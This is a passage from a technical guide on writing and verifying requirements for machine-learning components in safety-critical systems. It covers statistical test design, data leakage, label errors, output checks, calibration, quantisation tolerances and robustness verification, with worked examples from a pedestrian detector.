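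Their example of why the sampling procedure matters is a model that detects scratches on metal parts, 80% of which are blue and 20% red. In a simple random sample, the model can reach 80% accuracy by being right about every blue part and wrong about every red one. If testers draw equal numbers of each colour, 80% accuracy means the model is right about at least 60% of the red parts. Readers who don't know how the testers drew the sample can't tell whether 80% accuracy rules out a model that is wrong about every red part.

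The auditors have met several faults of this kind in practice:

- Developers trained and tested a model on data from Germany, Austria and Switzerland for use throughout Europe.
- Instead of collecting images in certain operating conditions, developers imitated the conditions with image filters, so neither the training nor the test included the real ones. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, in *Verification of the learned model*, make a related point about cars, for which robustness to changes in the weather means more than robustness to changes in image contrast.
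- Data for different parts of the domain came from different internet sources. If the recordings of each bird species come from a separate website, for example, a model can learn to recognise the audio compression instead of the song. It will then also do well on test recordings from the same websites.
- The test set was too small to support a confident conclusion, or the analysis of difficult cases revealed a systematic weakness that the team ignored because the overall score was good enough.

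A random test sample contains few rare cases. A situation that occurs in one encounter out of 1,000 has a 40% chance of not appearing at all among 915 encounters. Nessler and colleagues therefore go too far when they claim that a trustworthy system differs from a careless one "exclusively" in the precision of its domain definition and in statistical testing on that domain. Nessler and colleagues do allow testers to draw more cases from critical regions if they adjust the calculation. If half the test cases come from dusk but only 10% of real encounters do, and the model fails in 8% of cases at dusk and 2% by day, the overall failure rate is 0.1 × 8% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.6%, not the unweighted 5%. Schweighofer and colleagues are more cautious and call it an illusion that performance tests alone can settle the risks and qualities of a system.

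Borg and colleagues generated most of the crossings in SMIRK's verification images from a grid of four speeds (two walking and two running), seven angles and ten distances, with every combination equally common. The percentages they report describe performance on that grid and are useful for finding weaknesses. No confidence calculation can turn them into a failure rate on real roads, because the images are not a random sample of real crossings, in which most people walk and cross roughly at right angles.

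### How many cases the test needs

The simplest test allows no failures. If a model's true failure rate is *p* and the cases are independent, it gets through *n* cases without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, a model exactly at the limit must have at most a 5% chance of doing so:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, and therefore *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

A limit of 7% needs 42 cases, a limit of 0.1% needs 2,995, and a limit of one in a million needs about 3 million. For a small limit *p*, the number of cases is close to 3/*p*, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*. The formula assumes random inputs, so it doesn't apply when an attacker searches for an input that fails.

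A test of 42 cases rarely passes a bad model, but it also rejects many good ones. The table shows how the chance of passing each of four tests of the 7% limit depends on the model's true failure rate.

| Independent cases | Failures allowed | True rate 7% | True rate 5% | True rate 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 0 | 5% | 12% | 43% |
| 66 | 1 | 5% | 15% | 62% |
| 300 | 13 | 4% | 36% | over 99% |
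| 915 | 51 | 5% | 81% | over 99% |

All four give similar protection against a model at the limit. The larger tests mainly protect the manufacturer, whose model may be good enough but unlucky. If *p*₀ is the limit and *p*₁ the rate that the manufacturer expects, an 80% chance of passing takes approximately this many cases:

*n* = [(1.645 √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)]²

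The constants 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal distribution values for the 5% and the 80%. With a limit of 7% and an expected rate of 5%, the result is about 910 cases. Because failures come in whole numbers, the exact probabilities rise and fall slightly with *n*. A convenient choice that satisfies both conditions is 915 cases with at most 51 failures. Fifty-one failures are 5.6% of 915, so the observed rate has to be well below 7% to show that the true rate is below 7%.

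The number of test cases needed depends heavily on the expected failure rate. For a model with a true failure rate of 6%, the formula gives about 3,840. A manufacturer whose model is that close to the limit may find it cheaper to improve the model than to collect the test data.

### Correlated images and leaked test data

The 202,712 pedestrian images in SMIRK's verification set come from only 1,848 simulated crossings, 616 for each of the three human figures, with about 110 images per crossing. Successive images are a tenth of a second apart and nearly identical, so a detector that misses a pedestrian in one will probably miss the same pedestrian in the next. The number of images is far more than any of these calculations require, but it overstates how much independent evidence the set provides.

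The usual correction divides the number of images by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of images per crossing and ρ is the correlation between the results for two images of the same crossing. If ρ were 0.5, the divisor would be 55.5 and the 202,712 images would count as about 3,650 independent ones. If ρ were 1, they would count as 1,848. Testers seldom know ρ before the test, so it is safer to count each crossing once.

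For some claims, even the number of crossings overstates the sample size. SMIRK has to identify pedestrians irrespective of their appearance, but the tests of this requirement used only three figures. Even if these had been a random sample of people and none had caused difficulty, the testers could have concluded with 95% confidence only that fewer than 63% of people cause difficulty, since 0.37³ is about 0.05. One of the three, the road worker, did cause difficulty.

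Correlation between training and test data is worse, because it makes the model look better than it is. Schweighofer and colleagues describe a 2017 pneumonia detector developed with 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. The developers split the images randomly between training and validation, so X-rays of the same patient ended up in both sets and the model could recognise patients instead of the disease. When they later kept each patient's images together, the model performed worse. TÜV AUSTRIA's auditors have found the same mistake with images from one video sequence. They have also found teams that normalised data or selected features before separating the test set, which leaks information about the test cases into training.

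Borg and colleagues avoided this leak by keeping the images from each sequence together and using different human figures for development, internal testing and verification.

### Seven per cent of images and 99% of sequences

SMIRK's limit for sequences requires the component to miss a pedestrian in at most one of five consecutive images, in 99% of sequences. An engineer can check whether this fits the 7% limit for single images. If misses are independent, the probability of at most one miss in five images is

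0.93⁵ + 5 × 0.07 × 0.93⁴ = 0.696 + 0.262 = 0.958

A detector that only just met the image limit would therefore fail in 4.2% of sequences, when the requirement allows 1%. Reaching 99% would require a miss rate of about 3.3% per image. The two requirements don't strictly contradict each other, because the image limit applies within 50 metres and the sequence limit within 80, and a lower miss rate is always permitted. But a team that designed its detector to the 7% image limit would probably fail the sequence requirement.

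Misses are seldom independent, and their arrangement matters more than their number. A detector that missed every fifth image would pass in every sequence despite a miss rate of 20%. If the misses instead came in isolated pairs of adjacent images, a miss rate of 0.5% would reach the limit. Each pair lies within four overlapping sequences of five, so 25 pairs in 10,000 images would make 100 sequences fail, or 1%.

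The misses in SMIRK's results were heavily clustered. Without the safety cage, the detector missed 210 of 152,186 pedestrian images within 80 metres, or 0.14%. If those misses had been independent, about 3 sequences would have contained two or more of them, but the testers counted 201. With the safety cage, the component missed 2,972 images, or 2.0%. If those misses had been independent, 0.37% of sequences would have failed, well within the limit, but 2.3% did. The cage's design may be partly responsible, because once the cage has rejected an object as unfamiliar, it keeps rejecting it in later images.

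A limit for sequences or whole encounters should therefore come from the hazard, and testers should measure performance against it directly. The rate per image is useful for comparing versions during development, but it can't replace that measurement.

### Subgroups, retraining and reused test sets

If a model is exactly at the limit in ten subgroups, each separate test has a 5% chance of wrongly passing it, and the chance of at least one wrong pass is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. How much this matters depends on what a pass allows. If a manufacturer may switch on automatic braking in each country where the detector passes, it has about a 40% risk of at least one wrong release. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each subgroup must pass at the 0.5% level. In a test that allows no failures, this raises the number of cases needed for the 7% limit from 42 to 74 per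 subgroup.

The correction is unnecessary if the model must pass in every subgroup before anyone may use it. A model that is at the limit in even one subgroup has at most a 5% chance of passing that subgroup's test, so its chance of passing overall is also at most 5%. Schweighofer and colleagues want to control the chance of any wrong pass across all the minimum requirements, which is stricter than necessary here.

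A good model will often fail if every subgroup must pass. A model with an 80% chance of passing in each of ten subgroups has only an 11% chance of passing in all ten. Raising the overall chance to 80% would take about 1,840 cases per subgroup instead of 910. The clause at the beginning of this section has only three groups, but a component that fails in 5% of encounters in each group still has only a 53% chance of passing. To raise that chance, the manufacturer would need larger samples or a better detector.

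Repeated attempts create the same problem as separate releases, because the team needs only one pass. If a team retrains its model after each failure and tests ten versions, all exactly at the limit, it has a 40% chance of getting at least one through when it uses new cases each time. Schweighofer and colleagues suggest two remedies for models that developers keep updating. In fixed sequence testing, the team tests each version at the full 5% level, but after one version fails, no later version can pass. The fallback procedure is less strict and divides the 5% among the planned versions in advance. With five versions at 1% each, the second version gets 2% if the first passed and 1% if it failed. For the 7% limit with no failed cases allowed, the second version therefore needs 54 cases if the first passed and 64 if it failed.

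Both remedies require test cases that the developers don't know. Nessler and colleagues call the use of a fixed test set for certification a fallacy, because its contents will sooner or later influence the training, if only through what the engineers remember. They want testers to draw a new random sample after training, though they accept that this is expensive. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a report by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency and the company Daedalean, is less strict. It allows developers to evaluate several models on one test set, but only under careful control, since doing so could otherwise invalidate the performance guarantee. An independent laboratory can provide that control by keeping the cases and telling the developers only whether each version passed. This limits what the developers can learn,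 but they still need to correct for the number of attempts.

### Wrong labels

A test can't measure a failure rate much smaller than the error rate of its labels. If 1% of the labels are wrong, a perfect model appears to fail in 1% of cases and has no realistic chance of meeting a limit of 0.1%. Label errors also matter when the limit is less demanding. Suppose a model classifies images by whether they show a pedestrian and is wrong in 5% of them, while 2% of the labels are wrong independently of the model. The measured error rate is then 0.05 × 0.98 + 0.95 × 0.02, or 6.8%. In the test with 915 cases, these label errors reduce the model's chance of passing from 81% to about 8%.

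Errors that the model and the annotators share instead lower the measured miss rate. Suppose that 1,000 images each show one pedestrian and the model misses 70 of them, or 7%. If the annotators also overlooked 30 of those 70 people, because they were wearing dark clothes in deep shade, the test set contains 970 labelled pedestrians and 40 misses, so the measured miss rate is 4.1%.

Rechecking only the cases where the model and the label disagree inflates the measured performance, because it removes label errors that count against the model and leaves those that count in its favour. Testers should therefore also recheck a random sample of the cases where the two agree. Tests of language models need the same care, because the program that grades the answers may be faulty.

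Test results can be misleading even when the labels are exact. SMIRK's labels came from the simulator, which has the position of every pixel. In one image, the detector's box around a pedestrian's visible arm counted as a false positive. Borg and colleagues suspect that a single pixel below the arm had greatly enlarged the labelled box.

### Failure rates too low to test

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli argued that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability that life-critical software needs, because they would require too much testing. In civil aviation, the usual limit for a catastrophic failure is one in a billion flight hours. By the 3/*p* rule, a test would have to run for 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure to show that a system meets this limit. Butler and Finelli also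 examined reliability growth models, which predict future failures from how failures become rarer as engineers remove faults, and found that these models require too much testing as well.

The argument is about ordinary software, but the same arithmetic applies to a learned model. If a car has one relevant encounter every 10 hours, the 3 million encounters needed for a limit of one in a million take 30 million hours of driving. A simulator can produce them much faster, but the result then applies to simulated encounters, and someone still has to show that real ones are like them.

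Experts on software reliability largely accept the limitation. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, highly recommends statistical testing for validating software at its most demanding safety level. As *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out, the standard also recognises that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate with such testing.

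*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) concludes more broadly that tests can refute a claim about a learned model's behaviour but never prove the absence of defects, and that verification can't supply that proof as it can for traditional systems. This is a good reason not to write "shall never miss a pedestrian" and then rely on testing. The limitation matters less for a tolerance, which permits some failures, because a random sample can support a claim that the failure rate is below 7% or even 0.1%.

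Redundancy would make a low failure rate easier to verify if the detectors failed independently. Two detectors that each fail in one encounter out of 1,000 would then fail together in one out of a million, and testers could check each detector with 2,995 encounters. Butler and Finelli reject this approach in a companion paper, *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, because experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such low failure rates.

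Suppose two detectors each fail once in 1,000 encounters. If their failures are independent, the second still fails only once in 1,000 cases when the first has failed, so both fail together once in a million encounters. Checking for independence takes 2,995 cases in which the first detector fails, and collecting those takes about 3 million encounters, as many as testing the pair directly. If the second detector instead fails in 10% of those cases, perhaps because both have trouble with people in dark clothes, the joint rate is one in 10,000. Redundancy still makes the car safer, but it reduces testing only if engineers can obtain the first detector's failures more easily than by waiting for them, for example by staging difficult crossings on a test track.

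Another reply is that engineers may already have evidence, such as experience with an earlier version, a proof of some property, or a physical reason why certain failures can't happen. Bayesian statistics can combine this evidence with the test results. In a simple model, the earlier evidence counts as a number of failure-free cases that the testers add to their own. To claim a failure rate of at most one in a million after 3,000 new cases, they would have to count the earlier evidence as nearly 3 million cases, so almost the whole claim would rest on that judgement. Engineers may be able to argue that a short program contains no faults at all, but this is much harder to believe of a model that finds pedestrians in images, because every such model misses some.

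Monitoring in service can provide the missing cases. If 100,000 cars each drive for one hour a day and have one relevant encounter every 10 hours, the fleet has 3 million encounters in 300 days. But the public bears the risk while the evidence accumulates, so the manufacturer needs another safeguard, such as a driver who can brake. The failures also have to be recorded. A driver will notice needless braking, but if the detector misses a pedestrian and the driver brakes in time, nobody may record the miss.

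Because correct answers are hard to obtain in service, Schweighofer and colleagues recommend watching the inputs for changes and then checking performance on fresh labelled cases. They also give an upper bound on how much the average error can rise. Let *d* be the total variation distance between the tested population and the present one, which is the largest difference between their probabilities for any set of inputs. If the correct answer for each input has not changed, the average error can't change by more than *d*. With *d* = 0.03, a failure rate of 5% could rise to at most 8%. For camera images, *d* is difficult to estimate, so the bound is more useful as a reason to monitor the inputs than as a number to put in a requirement.

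Schweighofer and colleagues emphasise that the results of a statistical test hold only for the parameters tested, so updates limit how much evidence a fleet can collect about each version of a model. A manufacturer that retrains its detector every three months will have collected about 900,000 encounters with each version, enough to support a claim of roughly one failure in 300,000 encounters if no failures occurred.

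## Specifying output limits, normalisation and calibration

Unlike measuring a failure rate, checking an output property takes no labelled test cases, so software can check every output in service. But the property has to be true of every correct output, or the check will reject some correct ones. For example, "Pedestrians cross the road only at crossings" would be a poor output property because pedestrians also cross elsewhere.

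### From data type to physical plausibility

The table gives a requirement and a check for each kind of output property. All the figures are invented.

| Property | Requirement | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Type and shape | For each image, the runway detector shall output nine 32-bit floating-point numbers: two coordinates for each of four corners, and a confidence | Compare the data type and the number of values with the specification |
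| Finite values | No output shall be infinite or NaN ("not a number", the result of operations such as 0/0) | Test every value with the standard library function |
| Range and units | The distance to a pedestrian shall lie between 0 and 80, in metres | Accept the value only if it is at least 0 and at most 80; confirm the unit with objects at surveyed distances |
| Normalisation | Ten class scores shall each lie between 0 and 1 inclusive, and their sum shall lie within 0.000001 of 1 | Add the scores in 64-bit arithmetic and compare the sum with 1 |
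| Relations between outputs | The left edge of a box shall not lie to the right of its right edge, and both shall lie inside the image; no traffic light shall be both red and green | Compare the coordinates; evaluate each logical rule |
| Monotonicity | A patient's predicted risk shall not fall as the time horizon lengthens | Compare the risk at each horizon with the risk at the one before |
| Physical plausibility | The height implied by a pedestrian's box and the radar distance shall lie between 0.8 and 2.2 m | Calculate the height from the box, the distance and the camera's geometry |

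The wording of a range check can matter because every comparison of NaN with a limit is false. Software that rejects a distance below 0 or above 80 therefore lets NaN through, while software that accepts a distance only if it is at least 0 and at most 80 rejects it. A range check also misses many unit errors. If a pedestrian is 20 metres away and the model gives the distance in feet, the output is 66, which is still within the range.

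For the last row, an object 1 metre tall and 50 metres away covers about 18 pixels vertically in SMIRK's camera. An object whose box is 100 pixels tall at that distance would be 5.5 metres tall, so it can't be a pedestrian. The lower limit is a safety decision, because the check would also reject a toddler 75 centimetres tall.

### The tolerance on a sum of one

Most classifiers produce their scores with the softmax function. It converts raw scores *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, which can be any numbers, into

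*g*ⱼ = exp(*x*ⱼ) / (exp(*x*₁) + … + exp(*x*ₙ))

Softmax converts raw scores into values between 0 and 1 that sum to 1. For example, raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

A computer rounds the result of each operation, so the computed scores may not sum to exactly 1. Blanchard, Higham and Higham (2019), in *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions*, show that the relative error of each score is at most about (*n* + 3)*u*, where *u* is the largest relative error from rounding a single operation. The same bound applies to the error in the sum. In 32-bit arithmetic, *u* is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so the bound is about 0.0000008 for ten classes and 0.00006 for 1,000. A test with a tolerance of 0.01 would not detect that the software had dropped a class with a score of 0.005.

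In 16-bit arithmetic, *u* is about 0.0005, so the bound is 0.006 for ten classes and 0.49 for 1,000. The second figure is too large to be a useful tolerance. Blanchard and colleagues point out that the bound is pessimistic, and that a small multiple of √*n* can replace *n* under a probabilistic model of rounding. An engineer can also avoid the problem by calculating the softmax in 32 bits, even if the rest of the network uses 16.

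The bound assumes that no number exceeds the largest one the format can hold. In 16 bits that is about 65,500, which is less than exp(12), so the formula can divide infinity by infinity and produce NaN. The usual fix is to subtract the largest raw score from all of them first. This leaves the exact result unchanged, and Blanchard and colleagues found that this version is about as accurate as the original. Very small scores may still round to 0, so the range in the table includes 0.

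### Known rules that trained models break

Softmax ensures that a model's outputs sum to one, but training alone often fails to ensure other required properties. Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022) examined this in *ROAD-R*, using 22 driving videos of about eight minutes each. The task was to label each road user or traffic light with its type, actions and location, using 41 labels. They wrote 243 logical constraints, most of which forbid two labels from occurring together, such as red light and green light. Of about 2.2 trillion possible label combinations, about 5 million satisfy every constraint.

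They then trained six of the best video models of the time and counted a label as predicted if its score exceeded a threshold. At every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, more than 90% of predictions violated at least one constraint (the same group later reported at least 89%). All six models sometimes labelled a traffic light as both red and green.

Such contradictions may account for only part of the 90%, since many of the violations may come from missing labels. Most predictions broke about two constraints, and a prediction with no labels breaks exactly two, because every box must have a type and everything except a traffic light must have a location. The violation rate was also highest at the highest threshold, where the models predict the fewest labels.

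Giunchiglia and colleagues' 2023 paper on requirements tested whether diabetes predictions followed the rule that risk can't be lower over a longer period. Using data from UK Biobank, a health study with about 500,000 participants, they trained a separate model for each horizon from one to ten years, with nothing in the training to connect them. The predictions broke the rule for about 20% of patients with logistic regression and random forests, and for over 99% with neural networks and XGBoost, a method based on decision trees. These percentages don't show how serious the violations were, since a drop in predicted risk from 0.41% to 0.40% counts as much as one from 2% to 1%.

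Higher accuracy did not lead to better compliance in either study. The random forests had the fewest violations, although they were the least accurate models at the five-year horizon. In the driving study, one of the more accurate models violated more constraints than the least accurate one.

The driving study also shows how labelling errors can lead a team to drop a valid requirement. Giunchiglia and colleagues wanted constraints that were consistent with the existing dataset, so they kept only those that all the human labels satisfied. They dropped the rule that nothing can move towards the car and away from it at once, because some labels broke it. A team writing requirements for a product should correct the labels instead of dropping the rule.

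### Architecture, run-time checks and training

A model's architecture can guarantee that it never produces a forbidden output. For example, a single network that predicts diabetes risk over ten years could use softmax to divide 100% probability among eleven outcomes: a first diagnosis in each of the ten years, or no diagnosis. The predicted risk within *n* years is the sum of the first *n* probabilities, so it can't fall as *n* increases, because none of them is negative.

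If no such formula is available, developers can add a constraint layer, which moves the network's output to a permitted value, usually the nearest one. The layer may guarantee a permitted output only under certain conditions. One such layer, HardNet, enforces linear limits on outputs. According to *Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems* (2025), for every input, some combination of output values must satisfy all the limits, and the limits must be linearly independent, so there can't be more limits than outputs. The left and right edges of a box fail the second condition because they are two outputs with three limits: the left edge can't be below 0, the right edge can't be beyond the image width, and the left edge can't be to the right of the right edge. *CAffNet* (2026) describes a layer without this restriction.

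Nonlinear limits are harder to enforce. *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that adjusts the output in repeated steps and, under certain regularity conditions, satisfies the limits to any chosen tolerance. If the model uses this method, the requirement has to state the tolerance.

*CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) proposes a layer that guarantees outputs satisfy logical rules and scales to larger problems than earlier layers with such a guarantee. In a test of finding paths across 30 × 30 Warcraft maps, it produced a valid path every time. Approximate methods did so less than 7% of the time, and earlier exact methods ran out of time. A valid output can still be wrong, and in the Sudoku test only 66% of the boards were correct. The layer also blocks part of the signal used to adjust the network during training, so the training objective includes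 an extra term to restore it.

A run-time check guarantees that every output leaving the system meets the specified limits, whatever the model produces. The check is ordinary software, so engineers can trace and test it with conventional methods. However, it reduces availability, because the system needs a fallback whenever the check rejects an output. A check behind one of the driving models would have rejected about nine out of ten predictions. The requirement should therefore also limit rejections, for example to one image in 1,000 within the operational design domain.

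The software can also correct a forbidden output instead of rejecting it. Giunchiglia and colleagues used a logic solver to find the permitted set of labels with the fewest changes, which took at most about a millisecond. Every prediction then satisfied the constraints, but all six models became slightly less accurate. One model's average precision, a combined measure of precision and recall, fell from 30.78 to 30.56 out of 100. When the solver accounted for the model's reliability on each label, no model became less accurate. Nobody knows an efficient algorithm for this problem in general, so a system with more rules would need a time limit and a fallback.

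Encouraging a property in training adds no work at run time, but does not guarantee the property. Giunchiglia and colleagues added a penalty for breaking the constraints. In one version, scores of 0.6 for a red light and 0.7 for a green light incur a penalty proportional to 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. The penalty often made the models more accurate but never significantly reduced the number of predictions that broke a constraint. Combining a penalty with correction gave the best result, raising the same model's average precision to 31.81 and leaving no violations.

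### Corrections that hide faults

Clamping replaces a value outside the permitted range with the nearest limit. If the runway detector places a corner at pixel −40, clamping moves it to pixel 0. The output now passes the range check, but the corner is still wrong and the evidence of a fault is gone. Clamping can also hide NaN. In C, `fmin` and `fmax` return the other number when one argument is NaN, so they can turn a pedestrian detector's NaN confidence into 0, meaning no pedestrian, or 1, depending on which function is applied first.

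Constraint layers can also remove useful information from the output. In an example from Konathala and colleagues, a shape must be yellow, but the network scores yellow at 0.3 and two other colours at 0.5 and 0.2. The layer changes these scores to 0.405, 0.395 and 0.2 respectively. The new scores satisfy the rule, but they no longer show that the network scored a forbidden colour highest, which may indicate a faulty camera or a wrong rule.

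Correcting a sequence can also spread an error. Suppose a model predicts risks of 1.0%, 2.4%, 1.5% and 1.7% over successive horizons, and the software replaces each value with the highest so far. The result is 1.0%, 2.4%, 2.4% and 2.4%. If the original 2.4% was wrong, the last three values are now all wrong.

A requirement can allow small corrections without losing the evidence:

> The software shall check the model's output before correcting it. It may move a runway corner by at most 2 pixels to bring it inside the image, and shall reject the output if a larger change is necessary. It shall record every correction and rejection, and report a fault if they affect more than 1 in 1,000 outputs in any hour of operation.

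The figures are again invented. The 2 pixels should come from the detector's normal error, and the rate from its behaviour in testing.

### Confidence and calibration

Scores can sum to one without being calibrated, that is, without the stated confidence matching how often the model is right. Doubling the earlier raw scores to 4, 2 and 0 changes the normalised scores to 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. These still sum to one and the highest class is the same, but the confidence in it rises from 67% to 87%. If the model is right in 67% of such cases, only the original scores are calibrated.

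*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared a 5-layer network with a 110-layer one on small photographs in 100 classes. The larger network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. The paper suggests that once a network classifies almost all its training images correctly, further training can still improve the objective by raising the network's confidence. However, *VOLTA* (2026) cites a 2021 comparison in which two newer types of network were both accurate and well calibrated.

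The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Testers sort the predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ / *n*) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here *n*ₘ is the number of predictions in bin *m*, and *n* is the total. Suppose 200 predictions have confidences between 0.9 and 1, with a mean of 0.95, and 170 of them are correct. The accuracy is 170/200 = 0.85, so the gap between mean confidence and accuracy is 0.10.

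If the test has 800 other predictions and the gap in each of their bins is 0.01, the ECE is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.028. The model would meet a limit of 0.03, although its most confident predictions are wrong three times as often as their confidence implies. For high-risk applications, Guo and colleagues also define the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which here is 0.10.

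Temperature scaling is a common way to improve calibration. It divides the raw scores by a number *T* before the softmax:

*g* = softmax(*x* / *T*)

Engineers choose the *T* that gives the best calibration on data they did not use for training. With *T* = 2, raw scores of 4, 2 and 0 give 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 again. The order of the scores stays the same, so the model's accuracy doesn't change. Guo and colleagues found the method surprisingly effective on most of their datasets. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) calls it arguably the most common calibration method.

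A single value of *T* can't correct every error. In a model with two classes, *T* = 1.70 turns a confidence of 0.95 into 0.85, which closes the gap in the example. It also turns 0.99 into 0.94 and 0.60 into 0.56, even if those confidences were right. *VOLTA* cites a 2019 evaluation that found that models were less well calibrated after such scaling than earlier work had reported. Developers should therefore fix *T* before the acceptance test, and testers should use fresh cases.

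### What binned measures miss

Calibration errors can cancel within a bin, as *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes. Suppose a bin contains 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.91, of which 99 are correct, and another 100 with a confidence of 0.99, of which 91 are correct. Mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.95, so the gap between them is zero, but the predictions with a confidence of 0.99 are wrong nine times as often as they should be.

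Narrower bins reduce this problem but contain fewer predictions. If a bin has 20 predictions with a confidence of 0.95 and 17 are correct, the gap is again 0.10, but a perfectly calibrated model would get 17 or fewer correct about 8% of the time. A limit on "ECE" is also ambiguous because there are several versions of it. *h-calibration* (2025) uses versions with bins of equal width, with equal numbers of predictions per bin, and with a correction for bias, among others. A requirement has to name the version and the number of bins.

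Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, explain that no method can estimate the true calibration error accurately for every possible model and population, however large the sample. They propose rankECE as a substitute, which needs no bins. It sorts the predictions by confidence and calculates each one's error, which is 1 minus the confidence if the prediction is correct and 0 minus the confidence if it isn't. It then multiplies each error by the next one, adds up the products and divides the total by the number of predictions.

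If the model is calibrated, the products average zero. In the example with the hidden errors, they would average about 0.08² = 0.0064, so rankECE would detect the problem hidden by binning. However, its general guarantee requires about 228,000 cases, by Chatterjee and Barber's formula, for 95% confidence that the estimate is within 0.0064 of its expected value.

If the system acts only on confidences above a certain level, a requirement can test calibration there directly. For a car that brakes when the detector's confidence is at least 0.9, it could read:

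> Among predictions with a confidence of at least 0.9, accuracy shall be less than 5 percentage points below the mean confidence. After the developers have frozen the model and its temperature, the testers shall collect 300 such predictions, each from a different, randomly drawn encounter. The component passes if the number of correct predictions is no more than 6 below the sum of the 300 confidences.

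With a mean confidence of 0.95, the confidences sum to 285, so the component needs 279 correct predictions to pass. A model that is right 90% of the time, exactly at the limit, has about a 5% chance of passing, and one that is right 94% of the time has about an 80% chance. The clause limits only overconfidence, because underconfidence would make the car miss pedestrians, and the limit on misses already covers that.

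### Changes in outputs on embedded hardware

Test results apply only to the implementation of the model that was tested. Developers often train a model in 32-bit arithmetic and then convert it for a smaller processor, which can change its outputs. A format with fewer bits rounds more coarsely and may overflow. The order of additions can also change the result. In 16-bit floating-point arithmetic, (2048 + 1) + 1 is 2048, because 2049 rounds back to 2048, but 2048 + (1 + 1) is 2050. Compilers and processors also differ in when they round and in how they approximate functions such as the exponential.

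*Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) derives the permitted difference between the trained and converted models' outputs from the performance requirement. If a metric must stay below a limit *R*, the trained model must keep it below *R* by a margin *g*. Engineers then calculate a tolerance ε such that the converted model still meets the limit if none of its outputs differs from the trained model's by more than ε. Requiring identical outputs would avoid the need to set a tolerance, but is difficult to achieve.

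Valot and colleagues give the example of a network that estimates a helicopter's weight. Its mean absolute error on 4,288 test samples was 0.053, and the limit was 0.07. If no output changes by more than 0.017, the mean absolute error can't exceed the limit. The strictest condition came from *R*², the share of the variation in the true values that the estimates explain. *R*² was 0.841 and had to be at least 0.83, so they calculated that each output could change by at most 0.008.

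| Number format | Largest difference from the trained model | Within 0.008 |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point, on an embedded processor | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| 16-bit integer | 0.0004 | Yes |
| 14-bit integer | 0.002 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point | 0.003 | Yes |
| bfloat16 (16 bits, with fewer digits but a wider range) | 0.02 | No |
| 12-bit integer | 0.02 | No |
| 10-bit integer | 0.03 | No |

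The permitted difference of 0.008 is too large. The formula for *R*² uses the model's mean error, in which positive and negative errors partly cancel. In the worst case, conversion increases the magnitude of every error, so the formula should use the mean absolute error. With the published figures, this reduces the permitted difference to about 0.003. The 32-bit version is still far within this limit, but the 16-bit floating-point version is right at it.

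Their results for a second model, which estimates the loads on an aircraft, contain another discrepancy. The permitted difference is 0.015, but two versions with a largest difference of 0.01 are listed as failures. Rounding in the published figures might explain this. A requirement should state the permitted difference and the measured result to enough digits for a reader to check the verdict.

Comparing the two versions requires no labels, so engineers can use many more inputs than in the performance test. More inputs help because a difference measured on a sample is not a limit for all inputs, although a proof of the output's bounds could provide one. Valot and colleagues suggest also limiting the probability of exceeding ε. If the 4,288 samples were drawn independently and at random, and none exceeded ε, engineers could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.07% of inputs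 do.

A tiny difference in a classifier's raw scores can change its answer. If two classes score 2.003 and 2.001, a change of 0.002 in each can reverse their order. Valot and colleagues therefore calculate how far accuracy could fall for various values of ε and choose the largest value that keeps accuracy above the limit. A tiny difference can also change a detector's result when its confidence is near the threshold. The tolerance for outputs that must sum to one also depends on the number format, so a team that changes the format has to revise that tolerance.

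## Proving a property over a whole region of inputs

A test covers only the inputs that testers try, whereas a certificate is a proof that an output property holds for every input in a stated region. To obtain a certificate, an engineer rewrites the requirement as a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the outputs. A program called a verifier then searches for a violation, an input that satisfies the precondition but whose output breaks the postcondition.

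*On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* (Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues) distinguishes three verification results. If the verifier shows that no violation can exist, it has proved the property. If it finds an input that violates the property, it returns that input as a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network. If it runs out of time, or its method is too coarse to decide, the result is "unknown". Complete methods settle every query if they have enough time, while incomplete methods are faster but may return "unknown" however long they run.

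A requirement should state that "unknown" counts as a failure. Otherwise a developer could avoid an unwelcome counterexample by setting a short time limit.

### Local robustness

The property that researchers verify most often is local robustness, which means that small changes to an input *x* don't change the output much. For every *x′* with ‖*x′* − *x*‖ ≤ ε:

- a classifier must give the same class, so *f*(*x′*) = *f*(*x*);
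- a model with a numerical output must satisfy |*f*(*x′*) − *f*(*x*)| ≤ δ.

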